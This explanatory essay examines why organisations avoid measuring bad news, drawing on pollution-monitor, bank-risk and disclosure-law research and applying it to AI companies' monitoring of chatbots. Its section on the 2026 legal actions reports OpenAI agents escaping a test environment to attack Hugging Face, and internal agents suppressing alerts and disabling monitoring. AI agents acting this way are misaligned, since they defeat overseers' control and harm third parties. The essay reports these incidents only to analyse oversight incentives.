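Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that there was no formal study of such motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market. He relied on case studies and official investigations, including those into NASA's shuttle accidents, and on evidence about individuals. In one study he cites, by Choi and Lou, mutual fund managers traded more actively after a year of good results but no less actively after a bad one. In another, by Cheng and colleagues, managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, which they would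 hardly have done if they had privately expected a crash. Their purchases are good evidence that people inside an industry can be sincerely too optimistic about it, but they don't show that the managers got their optimism from one another.

### Testing whether ignorance is contagious

Bénabou also analysed a version in which people choose whether to learn the facts at all, and found that this kind of ignorance can spread too. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) tested the idea with 465 volunteers from the University of Nottingham's participant pool, in groups of about 27. At the end of the session, a group might have to listen to distressing screams through headphones.

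Each participant chose whether to find out immediately if the screams were coming or to wait. Finding out was free, and each person who did so lowered the volume of any screams for the whole group by about 2 points on a scale up to 100. Someone who cared only about hearing quieter screams would always have chosen to know, but 29% chose to wait.

The researchers told some groups that 80% of people in an earlier group had chosen not to know, and told the others that 20% had. They also explained that similar behaviour would mean a volume of about 90 in the first case and 60 in the second. Of the participants told 80%, 33% chose not to know, compared with 24% of those told 20%.

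Participants who heard the higher figure also expected to feel worse if they learned that the screams were coming, but their expected feelings about good news didn't change. Bénabou's explanation fits this better than conformity does, since a wish to fit in should make knowing less attractive whether the news is good or bad. It also means people looked less when the bad news would be worse, though the experiment varied how bad the screams would be, not how likely they were.

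The difference between 24% and 33% is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). The test treats participants as independent, but the researchers assigned each whole session to a single condition and ran only 17 sessions. The effect grew when they controlled for participants' characteristics, but the result still needs to be replicated.

The researchers also asked participants what they would do if various shares of their group chose not to know. About 42% would always find out and 9% never would. Another 21% would avoid knowing only if enough others did, while 19% would avoid it only if few others did. The rest switched back and forth.

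Avoidance rose even though followers and contrarians were so evenly matched, because the two groups had different switching points and expectations. Followers typically switched when about half the group avoided knowing, and the higher figure raised the avoidance they expected from 35% to 62%, past that point. Contrarians typically switched at about 40%, but they already expected 42% before the figure raised that to 64%, so most had no reason to change. A different shift in expectations might have moved the contrarians more than the followers, and expecting others to avoid knowing would then have limited avoidance.

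How many people avoid information therefore depends heavily on the mix of people in the group. Sonderegger and colleagues simulated groups made up of followers and people who never want to know. When those who never want to know rose from 10% to 20% of the group, the median share of people avoiding information rose from 22% to 100%. Real groups should be less prone to such a shift, because the largest type in the experiment always wanted to know.

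### When not knowing helps

Avoiding information isn't always a mistake. In *More effort with less pay*, Huck, Szech and Wenner (2025) had 238 people in Berlin spend an hour typing 60-character strings backwards. Most knew they had an equal chance of earning €1 or €0.10 for each correct string. In one version, participants could choose whether to learn their rate before they started, and 30 of 95 chose not to.

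The 30 participants who chose not to know their rate completed an average of 30 strings, while those who chose to know completed 21.3. More motivated people may prefer not to know, so the researchers also ran versions in which participants had no choice. People who weren't told their rate completed 28.0 strings on average, and people who were told completed 23.4, so not knowing evidently improved performance. Participants who knew that they would earn exactly €0.55, the average rate, also did worse than those who weren't told, completing only 24.7 strings.

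Huck and colleagues think that people who didn't know their rate were optimistic about it. Of the 30 who avoided the information, seven said they wanted to stay motivated in case the rate was low, and eight said they wanted to avoid stress or pressure. An engineer trying to improve a product might have similar reasons for not reading every complaint about it, and she might do worse work if her company forced her to read them all.

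This is a real objection to the idea that looking more is always better, but it has limits. Participants avoided news about their pay, not about the quality of their work. After each string, they all saw whether they had typed it correctly, even if they didn't know their pay rate. Their ignorance also harmed nobody else, whereas a company's ignorance of faults in its product can harm other people. The experiment supports sparing some employees frequent discouraging news, provided that somebody else reads it and can act on it.

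### How the evidence compares with the investor data

None of these studies tracked how often managers examined their data as results worsened, so they provide no direct evidence that managers look less when they expect bad news. They don't rule it out either, because a firm can respond to a bad quarter with new spending while its managers read fewer of the reports that would explain it.

The research on investors is much stronger on this point, because Sicherman and colleagues could compare daily logins with stock market movements that the logins didn't affect. The research on companies covers far more years and many kinds of firm, but it measures actions instead of attention. Arshad's experiment and the experiment with the screams both measured whether people sought information, but Arshad's varied what the information would cost a manager, and the other had volunteers make a single choice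 in a laboratory.

To get data comparable to the investor data, researchers would need companies' records of when managers opened their reports or dashboards. An outsider's measurements can partly replace those records if the outsider measures the same thing as the organisation. Researchers can then check whether the organisation's readings go missing when the outsider's readings are bad.

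## Do organisations measure less when they expect bad readings?

Some organisations do, but they seem to be a minority. When local governments in the United States expected dirty air, most of their pollution monitors kept recording as usual, while a few clusters recorded less. Large banks kept measuring their risks, but they were more likely to underestimate them when a high estimate would have been expensive.

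An organisation can avoid reporting a bad reading by skipping the measurement, by using a lenient method, or by measuring properly and withholding the result. For example, a company with a chatbot could leave this week's transcripts unread, read them with a very narrow definition of harm, or read them carefully and tell nobody what it found. Only the first lowers the share of transcripts reviewed, so a company can review every transcript and still produce a misleading record.

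### Pollution monitors that stop on bad days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on air pollution, but state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. A county that fails faces expensive restrictions on its factories. The EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and it leaves the missing days out of its calculations. An agency that skips dirty days therefore makes its air look cleaner. Many agencies also know which days those will be, because they forecast pollution and issue public alerts when they expect it to be bad.

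Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, used the alerts as a record of when each agency expected bad air, and checked whether its monitors stopped working at those times. They started with a rooftop monitor at a fire station in Jersey City, which recorded nothing for 13 days in September 2013, its longest gap in a decade. During the gap, lane closures at the nearby George Washington Bridge, later found to be an act of political revenge, caused five days of traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

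A single gap is not enough evidence, so the study covered 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. The monitor produced readings on 88% of scheduled days in the comparison periods, 11 to 30 days before and after each alert. That share was about 10 percentage points lower in the week around an alert. On the alert day and the day before, it was 28.6 points lower than in the comparison periods, a fall of about a third. Over 21 alerts, that amounts to about six more alert days without a reading than expected.

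Six missing days could be due to chance. To check, the researchers picked 21 random dates, treated them as the alert dates, and repeated this 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the random sets gave a difference as large as the real one.

Mu and colleagues then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. It flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159, compared with about 68 expected by chance. The test could also flag monitors that recorded *more* around alerts, but the excess over chance came from those that recorded less. A stricter version, designed to limit false alarms to about one in twenty flagged monitors, flagged 5.2%, or about 71.

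The flagged monitors were clustered in certain places, which suggests that local or state agencies played a part. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of them. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but it flagged only 2 of 51 in Philadelphia and 1 of 29 in Chicago, no more than chance would produce in either city. The evidence is weak even for some of the fourteen. Los Angeles, for example, had 4 flagged monitors out of 72, about as many as one would expect if nobody there had ever skipped a day. The test can miss offenders, especially where there were few alerts, but it gives no reason to think that the typical agency switches off its monitors.

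### Could the gaps be innocent?

Mu and colleagues showed their results to two EPA specialists, who offered a benign explanation: agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance so that they are ready for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that any such maintenance made the monitors miss the very pollution they were being prepared for.

Bad weather doesn't explain the gaps well, though it could in principle cause both pollution and equipment faults. Machine-learning models trained to predict gaps from the weather did no better than a rule that never predicts a gap. Staff overload doesn't fit well either. Staff often have to collect the filters from particle monitors by hand and might fall behind in a busy week, but ozone monitors take their samples automatically, and some of them showed the same drop.

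The location of the flagged monitors also suggests that the agencies' incentives played a role. Monitors were more likely to be flagged in counties that had at some point broken the federal limits, even compared with other counties in the same state.

Nearby monitors and satellite-based estimates provide a separate check by showing roughly what a monitor would have recorded on the days it missed. At flagged monitors for fine particles, high pollution was more common on missed days than on recorded days, but this was not true at the other monitors. About 2.7% of the days missed by flagged monitors would have exceeded the daily limit, or less than one day a year per monitor. The gaps made the air look cleaner than it was, whether or not the agencies intended this.

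### What a missing day costs

Mu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an agency might leave such gaps. Suppose a period has *N* days, of which *n*ᵥ break the limit. The agency reports *r*ᵥ of these dirty days and *r*꜀ clean ones. Each measurement costs *c*, the regulator charges a fine *p*ᵥ that grows with the number of dirty days reported, and it charges a penalty *p*ₘ that grows with the number of missing days. The agency minimises

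*p*ᵥ(*r*ᵥ) + *p*ₘ(*N* − *r*ᵥ − *r*꜀) + *c*(*r*ᵥ + *r*꜀).

A clean day and a dirty day cost the same to measure and fill a gap equally well, but only the dirty day brings a fine. The agency therefore reports dirty days only after it has run out of clean ones. It reports every day only if the penalty for the first missing day is at least the cost of measuring that day plus the fine for one more violation. If a measurement costs $100 and the extra fine is $5,000, that penalty must be at least $5,100. A rule that tolerates gaps on a quarter of all days sets that penalty close to zero.

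American power stations face a much harsher rule under the EPA's Acid Rain Program. If a plant records less than 90% of its hourly sulphur dioxide emissions, the regulator can fill the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours, so the plant gains nothing by creating such gaps. Plants in the programme recorded about 99.4% of the required data between 2015 and 2019.

But measuring more can also be dishonest. Mu and colleagues cite research in which local agencies tested drinking water more to avoid appearing to break the standards, presumably because extra clean samples dilute a bad one. Polluters can respond to monitoring too. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found dirtier air on days when monitors were idle under a published schedule.

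### Banks that expect smaller losses than they get

Banks can't easily skip measuring their risks, because regulators use the figures to decide how much capital each bank needs. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. For a bank's trading business, the central figure is value-at-risk, the loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely, usually on 1 trading day in 100. A lower estimate means the bank needs less capital.

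A bank that reports a low value-at-risk may be dishonest, or it may just be cautious. One can tell which by counting breaches, the days when the bank loses more than its estimate. A bank that estimates its risk correctly should have a breach on about 1 day in 100, whether it is reckless or cautious.

Suppose a bank's true daily value-at-risk is £10 million but it reports £8 million. The Basel international banking rules multiply the daily figure by √10 to scale it up to ten days, then by at least three, so the bank needs about £76 million of capital instead of £95 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 3 days in 100, or about eight times in a year of 250 trading days, compared with two or three times if it had reported accurately. Five or more of these breaches in a year raise the multiplier, but that happens later, when the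 bank may find it easier to raise capital.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the breaches of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to the 0.63 or so that accurate estimates would produce. But the average was only 0.09 per quarter from 2002 to 2006, and it rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009.

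Even banks that report their risk honestly can have more breaches in a crisis, so Begley and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. When a bank started a quarter with one standard deviation less capital, it had 1.17 more breaches in that quarter. They estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%, as in the example above. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in capital was associated with 4.35 more breaches.

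### A step in the rules

Perhaps these banks simply had bad models. A bank that misjudged the crisis would lose money, run short of capital and have more breaches without intending to mislead anyone.

Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out using a threshold in the Basel rules. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in the "green" zone and faces no special scrutiny. With five to nine, it enters the "yellow" zone, where it must defend its model to the regulator and hold more capital. A bank that can still stay green has a strong reason to estimate cautiously, but a bank that expects to end up in the yellow zone anyway has much less to lose from another breach. Incentives therefore change abruptly at the threshold, and there is no obvious reason for the quality of the bank's model to change there too.

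Banks with at most three breaches in the previous three quarters could expect to stay green, and they averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter. Banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. More past breaches may also indicate a worse model, so it is more informative to compare banks near the step between three and four breaches. Banks with two or three past breaches averaged 0.50, while those with four to seven averaged 2.48. There was no meaningful difference at artificial steps placed elsewhere.

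The argument is clever, but there were only 24 cases in the yellow group. Two to seven breaches is also a wide range, and a bank with seven may well have a worse model than a bank with two. The results come mostly from the crisis. When the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 was left out, the link between capital and breaches was indistinguishable from zero in the study's stricter analysis. The study is good evidence that banks' estimates failed most where capital was short in a crisis, but weaker evidence that banks intended them to fail.

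The pollution agencies' monitors stopped when a bad reading was likely, whereas these banks underestimated their risk when a high figure would be costly. These conditions often coincide, because banks lose capital in bad times, but a bank can also be short of capital in a calm market.

### Different banks, same borrower

Several banks often share one large loan, and each makes its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower chances of default. The banks were judging the same borrower, so differences in their customers can't explain the gap.

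An earlier version of the study, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers fifteen banks and 14,870 loans. The gap between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, which could change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third.

The link between low capital and low risk estimates may reflect more than optimism. It held when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for loans that outsiders find hard to judge. A bank should charge a lower interest rate to a borrower it believes is safe, but low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the rates they charged. Plosser and Santos conclude that these estimates contained less information. Some banks may also have known more about their borrowers than they reported.

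### How to get a lower number without breaking the rules

Banks have considerable freedom in how they calculate value-at-risk. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines how 17 large banks used that freedom between 2002 and 2019.

A bank can estimate risk by replaying past market movements or by generating a wide range of random scenarios, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Banks that used Monte Carlo reported at least 10% more risk. The rules required only one year of past data, and banks that used more reported about 50% more risk. Hardly any bank changed how much data it used, so the 50% figure mostly compares different banks and may partly reflect other differences between them. Scaling up a one-day loss gave estimates about 13% higher than modelling a ten-day loss directly. Banks with little capital were about 30% less likely to make the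 stricter choices.

These choices rarely led to penalties. In the bell-curve example, a bank that understates its risk by 10% can expect four or five breaches a year, so it has about an even chance of staying in the green zone. Counting breaches catches large understatements fairly well but often misses small ones. Supervision seems to help. Mariathasan and colleagues found that where there were more supervisors per bank, banks with little capital chose much the same models as the others. In the journal version, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) add that banks with a more lenient simulation method reported lower risk but had higher actual risk.

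### Skipped, softened or withheld?

Only the pollution study concerns measurements that nobody seems to have taken. Even in that study, an agency could have taken a reading and discarded it, because the federal database shows only that none arrived. Mu and colleagues think this is unlikely because a failed quality check usually removes a long stretch of data, not a few days around an alert.

The bank studies are about lenient measurement. Every bank produced a figure, and the question was whether it was too low. Mariathasan and colleagues have the most direct evidence of leniency, because they could see which methods the banks chose. Begley and colleagues could see only the estimates and the breaches, so they can't rule out that a bank calculated a more accurate figure and didn't report it.

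Withholding is the hardest to prove, because an outsider has to know that the missing figure exists. *Corporate Omissions* (2026) comes closest to proving it. It estimates the direct carbon emissions that companies did not disclose and places many of the missing figures at the high end, so the usual methods understate total emissions. But a company that publishes no figure may be withholding a bad one, or it may never have measured its emissions.

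### Could outsiders check an AI company in the same way?

The researchers studying pollution and banks could compare each organisation's figures with evidence that didn't depend on the organisation's willingness to measure. Some of these checks have rough equivalents for AI.

| What researchers compared the figures with | Who used it | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own forecast | Mu and colleagues | Safety tests that a developer publishes before release |
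| Outside measurements of the same thing | Mu and colleagues | Test questions that researchers send to a public chatbot |
| Other organisations' estimates of the same thing | Plosser and Santos | Failure rates from several deployers of one model |
| Later events | Begley and colleagues | Collisions involving self-driving cars |

Like a pollution alert, a published safety test shows when a developer had reason to expect trouble, but not whether the developer then checked for it. Mu and colleagues could identify missing readings because each monitor was supposed to record every day. AI companies rarely publish a schedule for their reviews, so skipped reviews are harder to spot.

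Researchers can send the same questions to a public chatbot every week and see whether its answers get worse. This is like measuring air by satellite, except that a satellite observes the actual air, while test questions only imitate real users. Researchers could also compare deployers that use the same model. The banks in the loan study were judging the same borrower, but a bank's chatbot and a hospital's chatbot answer different questions, so their counts of problems could differ even if both reported honestly.

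Later events are useful if they come to light without the company's help. A collision damages a car and often involves another driver who has a reason to report it. Someone who gets worse after following a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect the two, and even if they do, they may tell only the company.

Another advantage of value-at-risk is that it commits the bank to a number that events can contradict. An AI developer could similarly predict that a certain failure will occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. An auditor who checked 30,000 conversations at random would expect to find at most about three failures if the prediction was right, and about nine if the true rate was three times the predicted limit. The auditor would need access to the developer's logs and a definition of failure that the developer couldn't change afterwards.

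The auditor would also have to stay independent. China transferred control of local air monitoring stations to outside firms chosen by the central government. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments then bought significantly more from the firms assigned to monitor them. An AI company could put its auditor in the same position by hiring it for other work.

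## Why might a company prefer not to know?

A fault that a company knows about can cost it more than one it hasn't found, especially if other people bear most of the harm. A company in this position has a financial reason to avoid finding faults, even if none of its employees mind bad news. Whether it monitors its systems less or more closely when it suspects a problem depends largely on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

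### When looking pays

Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot has a serious fault. Let *p* be the chance that the fault exists and *c* the cost of a review that would certainly find it. Once the company knows about the fault, it has to repair it and tell customers, and it may lose sales. Together these cost *F*. If nobody finds the fault, it does harm worth *H*, mostly to users. The company eventually bears a share *q* of that harm through compensation, fines and lost business.

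A company that doesn't look expects to lose *pqH*. A company that looks pays *c* for certain and *F* with probability *p*, so it expects to lose *c* + *pF*. The gain from looking is the difference:

*pqH* − (*c* + *pF*) = *p*(*qH* − *F*) − *c*.

Say that a known fault costs 50 and an unfixed one does harm worth 200, both in thousands of pounds.

| Share of the harm that the company bears | Gain from looking if *p* = 0.1 | Gain from looking if *p* = 0.5 |
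|---|---|---|
| 15% | −2 − *c* | −10 − *c* |
| 50% | 5 − *c* | 25 − *c* |
| 100% | 15 − *c* | 75 − *c* |

The bottom row also roughly shows what society as a whole would gain. The company breaks even on fixing a known fault at *q* = 0.25, where its share of the harm equals the cost of repair. Stronger suspicion of a fault makes a review more attractive to the company if its share is above 0.25, but less attractive if its share is below that, even though the public would gain more from the review.

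At *q* = 0.15 the gain is negative whatever *p* is, so the company would never review transcripts, and its review rate couldn't fall as a serious fault became more likely. The rate can fall only if the company has another reason to review when a fault is unlikely. Suppose a review costs 10, but reading the transcripts also leads to product improvements worth 15. The company then gains 3 from a review when *p* is 0.1 and loses 5 when *p* is 0.5, so it reads the transcripts until it thinks a serious fault is more than 25% likely, then stops. To an outsider, this would look like the behavior of the investors who logged in less after the market fell, though nobody at the company is distressed.

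The formula also assumes that a company repairs what it finds. At *q* = 0.15 it would rather not, since repair costs 50 and the company's share of the harm is only 30. If it could find the fault and safely do nothing, looking would cost it only *c*. So the company benefits from not knowing about a fault only if knowing could hurt it. A law may force the company to report what it knows, a court may punish it more severely for having known, or an employee may leak the file.

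Several things keep *q* low. If users trace 30% of the harm to the chatbot and the company pays for half of that, *q* is 0.15. Harm to strangers doesn't lose the company any customers. A company also can't pay out more than it has. If a fault could do harm worth 2,000 and the company has only 40 to lose, it won't spend 50 on a repair, even if the law makes it fully liable. A company can therefore have the least reason to look for the worst faults.

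### When the law punishes detection

Trying to remedy this by raising *q* with heavier penalties can backfire in corporate crime. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) points out that a firm that polices its employees deters some crimes but also makes the authorities more likely to discover the rest, for which the firm is liable. If the second effect is larger, policing raises the firm's expected penalties, and heavier penalties give it more reason to police less.

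Suppose a firm's employees commit ten offences a year, each doing harm worth 15. The government detects 10% of offences and fines the firm 150 for each one, so the firm expects to pay 150 a year. If the firm starts monitoring, offences fall to six, but its files help the government detect 30% of them. The firm now expects to pay 6 × 0.3 × 150 = 270, which is 80% more, even though it has prevented four offences. Doubling the fine would only double the amount the firm loses by monitoring.

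*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make wrongdoers more likely to be caught. Making a firm liable for all its employees' misconduct gives it good reason to invest in prevention, but may not do the same for policing. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents are a filter that blocks dangerous answers and a team that reads transcripts. A company that fears liability might pay for the filter but be reluctant to pay for the team, because the team, unlike the filter, would create a record of harmed users that a court could read.

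They propose a high penalty, reduced if the firm monitors, investigates and reports. A firm that does its duty still pays the harm divided by the chance of detection, which in the example is 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50 for each detected offence. A firm that neglects its duty continues to pay 150 for each. In total, the firm that monitors expects to pay 6 × 0.3 × 50 = 90, compared with 150 for the firm that doesn't. Monitoring saves it 60, which equals the harm that monitoring prevents.

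Arlen and Kraakman think full immunity would be too generous. A firm that can escape all liability by taking reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it does too much of whatever causes the harm. An AI company with such immunity would have little reason to hold back a chatbot that did more harm than good, as long as the company monitored it properly.

American authorities had already tried several forms of leniency. Federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 reduced the penalties for firms that carried out certain compliance duties. The Justice Department's antitrust division and the EPA announced that they would generally not bring criminal charges against firms that took suitable steps to deter, report and correct wrongdoing. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states also had some form of environmental audit privilege, which limits the use of a firm's own audit as evidence against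 it. Arlen and Kraakman thought that neither the guidelines nor the privileges gave firms enough incentive to monitor, investigate and report. A privilege removes one reason for a firm not to audit itself, but doesn't by itself give the firm a reason to report what it finds.

The theory mainly concerns employees who break the law on purpose, while a chatbot that invents a refund policy is more like an accident. Arlen and Kraakman say their analysis also applies, with some modifications, to unintentional wrongs for which a firm is liable regardless of fault. But their argument is theoretical and doesn't show how many firms cut back their monitoring for this reason.

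### When disclosure discourages testing

A duty to disclose can have a similar effect on a company that isn't liable for anything. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to find out how much harm their products are likely to do. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are wary of a firm that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it has bad results or no results. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm has to publish whatever it finds, so it can only be sure of keeping bad results from customers by not investigating the risk.

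Suppose that a product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be harmless or to do every buyer £40 of harm. The firm has 100 potential customers, whose valuations of the product, before allowing for any harm, are spread evenly from £0 to £100, and it charges the price that earns it the most. It earns £2,500 if customers know that the product is harmless, £900 if they know that it does £40 of harm, and £1,600 if they know only that the average harm is £20.

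Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns either £2,500 or £900, for an average of £1,700. A firm that doesn't test earns £1,600, so the test is worth £100 to the firm.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms test. The silent firms are then a mixture of those that didn't test and those that tested and got bad results. Customers expect about £27 of harm from them, and each earns about £1,344. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning £2,500, and if the result is bad, it says nothing and earns £1,344. The test is now worth about £578. A firm that could test for £120 would do so if disclosure were voluntary but not if it were mandatory.

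Polinsky and Shavell don't conclude that mandatory disclosure is a mistake. Once a firm has a result, customers are better off if they see it, and either rule can come out ahead depending on which effect is larger. Nor is more testing always better. In the example, a published result is worth about £150 to the firm and its customers together, so a £300 test would be a waste, yet firms would run it under voluntary disclosure. (The calculation leaves out repairs, which are the main reason to test a chatbot.)

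According to Bar-Gill and Porat's *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017), Shavell (1994) found that mandatory disclosure leads to the best possible outcome if buyer and seller are equally well informed before the seller investigates, and that voluntary disclosure doesn't. This account is more accurate than citing Shavell's paper as an argument against compulsory disclosure, as people sometimes do. Bar-Gill and Porat show that the result for mandatory disclosure fails if the seller already knows more than the buyer. AI companies are usually in that position, since a company that has received 300 complaints, for example, knows more than its customers do before it reads any transcripts.

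In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, all firms start with the same expectations, so it can't show directly how suspecting a problem affects a firm's decision to test. But they note that if firms did have different expectations, customers would take a failure to test as a bad sign. A firm that suspected a problem would then gain less from staying ignorant. This requires customers to notice that a firm hasn't tested, and few chatbot users have any idea how many transcripts the company reads.

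Liability changes the result if firms always compensate customers in full. Customers then no longer care how risky the product is, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. This is the case of *q* = 1, in which the company's interest in looking matches the public's. But full compensation is hard to imagine for a chatbot whose victims often don't know what harmed them. If firms pay for harm only when they have been careless, and all of them take enough care to avoid paying, the conclusions stay the same.

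### Making companies test

If a duty to disclose makes companies test less, the law can also require them to test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would then do no harm if the regulator knew exactly which tests to require. In practice, the regulator doesn't know this. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but needn't find out whether the smoke is poisonous.

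A company that expects bad results from testing its product's smoke can pass the flame test and not test the smoke. An AI company might likewise test its chatbot only on a list of medical questions that the regulator wrote two years ago, while its users ask about something else. A company required to read a random sample of real conversations would find it harder to avoid bad results, because it wouldn't choose the questions, though it could still define faults narrowly.

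Testing duties and leniency complement each other. The duty makes a company look at what the regulator has thought of, and leniency gives it less reason to avoid looking at everything else. Both depend on whether the regulator can tell that the company has really looked, which is easier for a brake test than for a judgement about a transcript.

### Did the legal actions of 2026 punish looking?

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not part of a public product, but the legal response will affect how any AI company thinks about monitoring.

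A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California was formally investigating the company by August and served it with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). California sued on 16 November.

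In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

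The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly accuses OpenAI of failing to look for problems. It alleges that the company developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. OpenAI claims to have learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. A company may ignore signs to avoid bad news, or miss them just because it is overloaded. The complaint treats both as failings and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which would make ignorance a poor defence.

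*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The state also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is an argument for a higher *q*.

But some of the evidence against OpenAI is available only because the company looked for problems and disclosed what it found. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint cites this number to suggest that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also cited two of OpenAI's publications. In one, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts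 and disable monitoring. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company had supplied only a "smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. A spokesman told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

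So the suit would make it more expensive to fail to monitor, to withhold findings and, as a side effect, to have found a lot. The net effect on a company's incentives isn't obvious. In the earlier example, a company with *q* = 0.15 bore 30 of the harm and paid 50 for a known fault. If such lawsuits raised its share of the harm to 60 but also raised the cost of a known fault to 70, it would still prefer not to know. It would gain from looking only if its share of the harm exceeded the cost of a known fault.

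The claim that OpenAI misled the public might lead a cautious lawyer to advise companies to promise less about their monitoring, because a company can deceive people about its monitoring only if it has told them something about it. The FTC's power to pursue deceptive practices raises the same problem, though the FTC can also pursue unfair practices, which may not require a broken promise. Document demands also burden a company that keeps thorough records more than one that keeps few.

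The lawsuit probably gives companies more reason to look for problems than to avoid finding them, because its central accusation is poor monitoring and because Hugging Face would have noticed the attack whatever OpenAI did. When outsiders are unlikely to discover a fault, companies could easily have more reason not to look for it. This is a judgement about incentives, since California has yet to prove its allegations and a subpoena isn't a penalty. A clear promise to treat companies more leniently for faults they find and report themselves would do more to encourage monitoring.

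### What practitioners say

Law is only one influence on *q* and *c*. Practitioners at NIST's workshops in April and May 2025 talked about customers and budgets at least as much as about law. The workshops included about 200 outside experts, among them developers and deployers, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues quote participants anonymously.

Participants repeatedly mentioned competition. One said that customers have to want monitoring, since otherwise they have no incentive to pay for it as an extra feature. Another complained that AI companies want to "move fast and break things" even where the consequences of failure are serious. Participants also saw few requirements or incentives for developers and deployers to worry about harm to people, which means they saw *q* as low.

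Other participants said that organisations may choose not to monitor because it is expensive, and that either monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must be willing to pay more for it. They mentioned the cost of keeping people involved, the difficulty of hiring experts, and the computing needed to follow an AI agent through a long task. Bureaucracy adds delays, and one participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the full rules on human subjects.

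A high monitoring cost doesn't produce the ostrich pattern, though. A company that bears half of the harm in the earlier example gains 50 by repairing a fault that exists. If a review costs 2, the company looks whenever *p* is above 0.04. If a review costs 10, it looks only when *p* is above 0.2. The higher cost therefore makes it skip reviews when a fault seems unlikely, but it still reviews when one seems likely.

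The remark in Rao and colleagues' paper that comes closest to describing strategic ignorance is that some people have an incentive to shield information that is "socially useful, but personally disfavorable". The paper also cites earlier research that identifies legal exposure as a barrier to transparency. Both points concern what companies disclose, not how closely they monitor their systems. The workshops are good evidence that practitioners think the incentives to monitor are weak, but they can't show how many companies respond to those incentives or whether any monitor less when they suspect a problem.

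### When there are too many alerts

Overload also lowers the review rate in bad weeks, even when nobody wants to avoid finding problems. Suppose a team can review 500 alerts a day and picks them at random, and one alert in ten is a real incident. On a quiet day with 400 alerts, the team reviews them all and finds all 40 incidents. On a bad day with 2,000 alerts, it reviews a quarter of them and finds 50 of the 200 incidents. In the company's records, incidents rise by a quarter, although they have actually increased fivefold.

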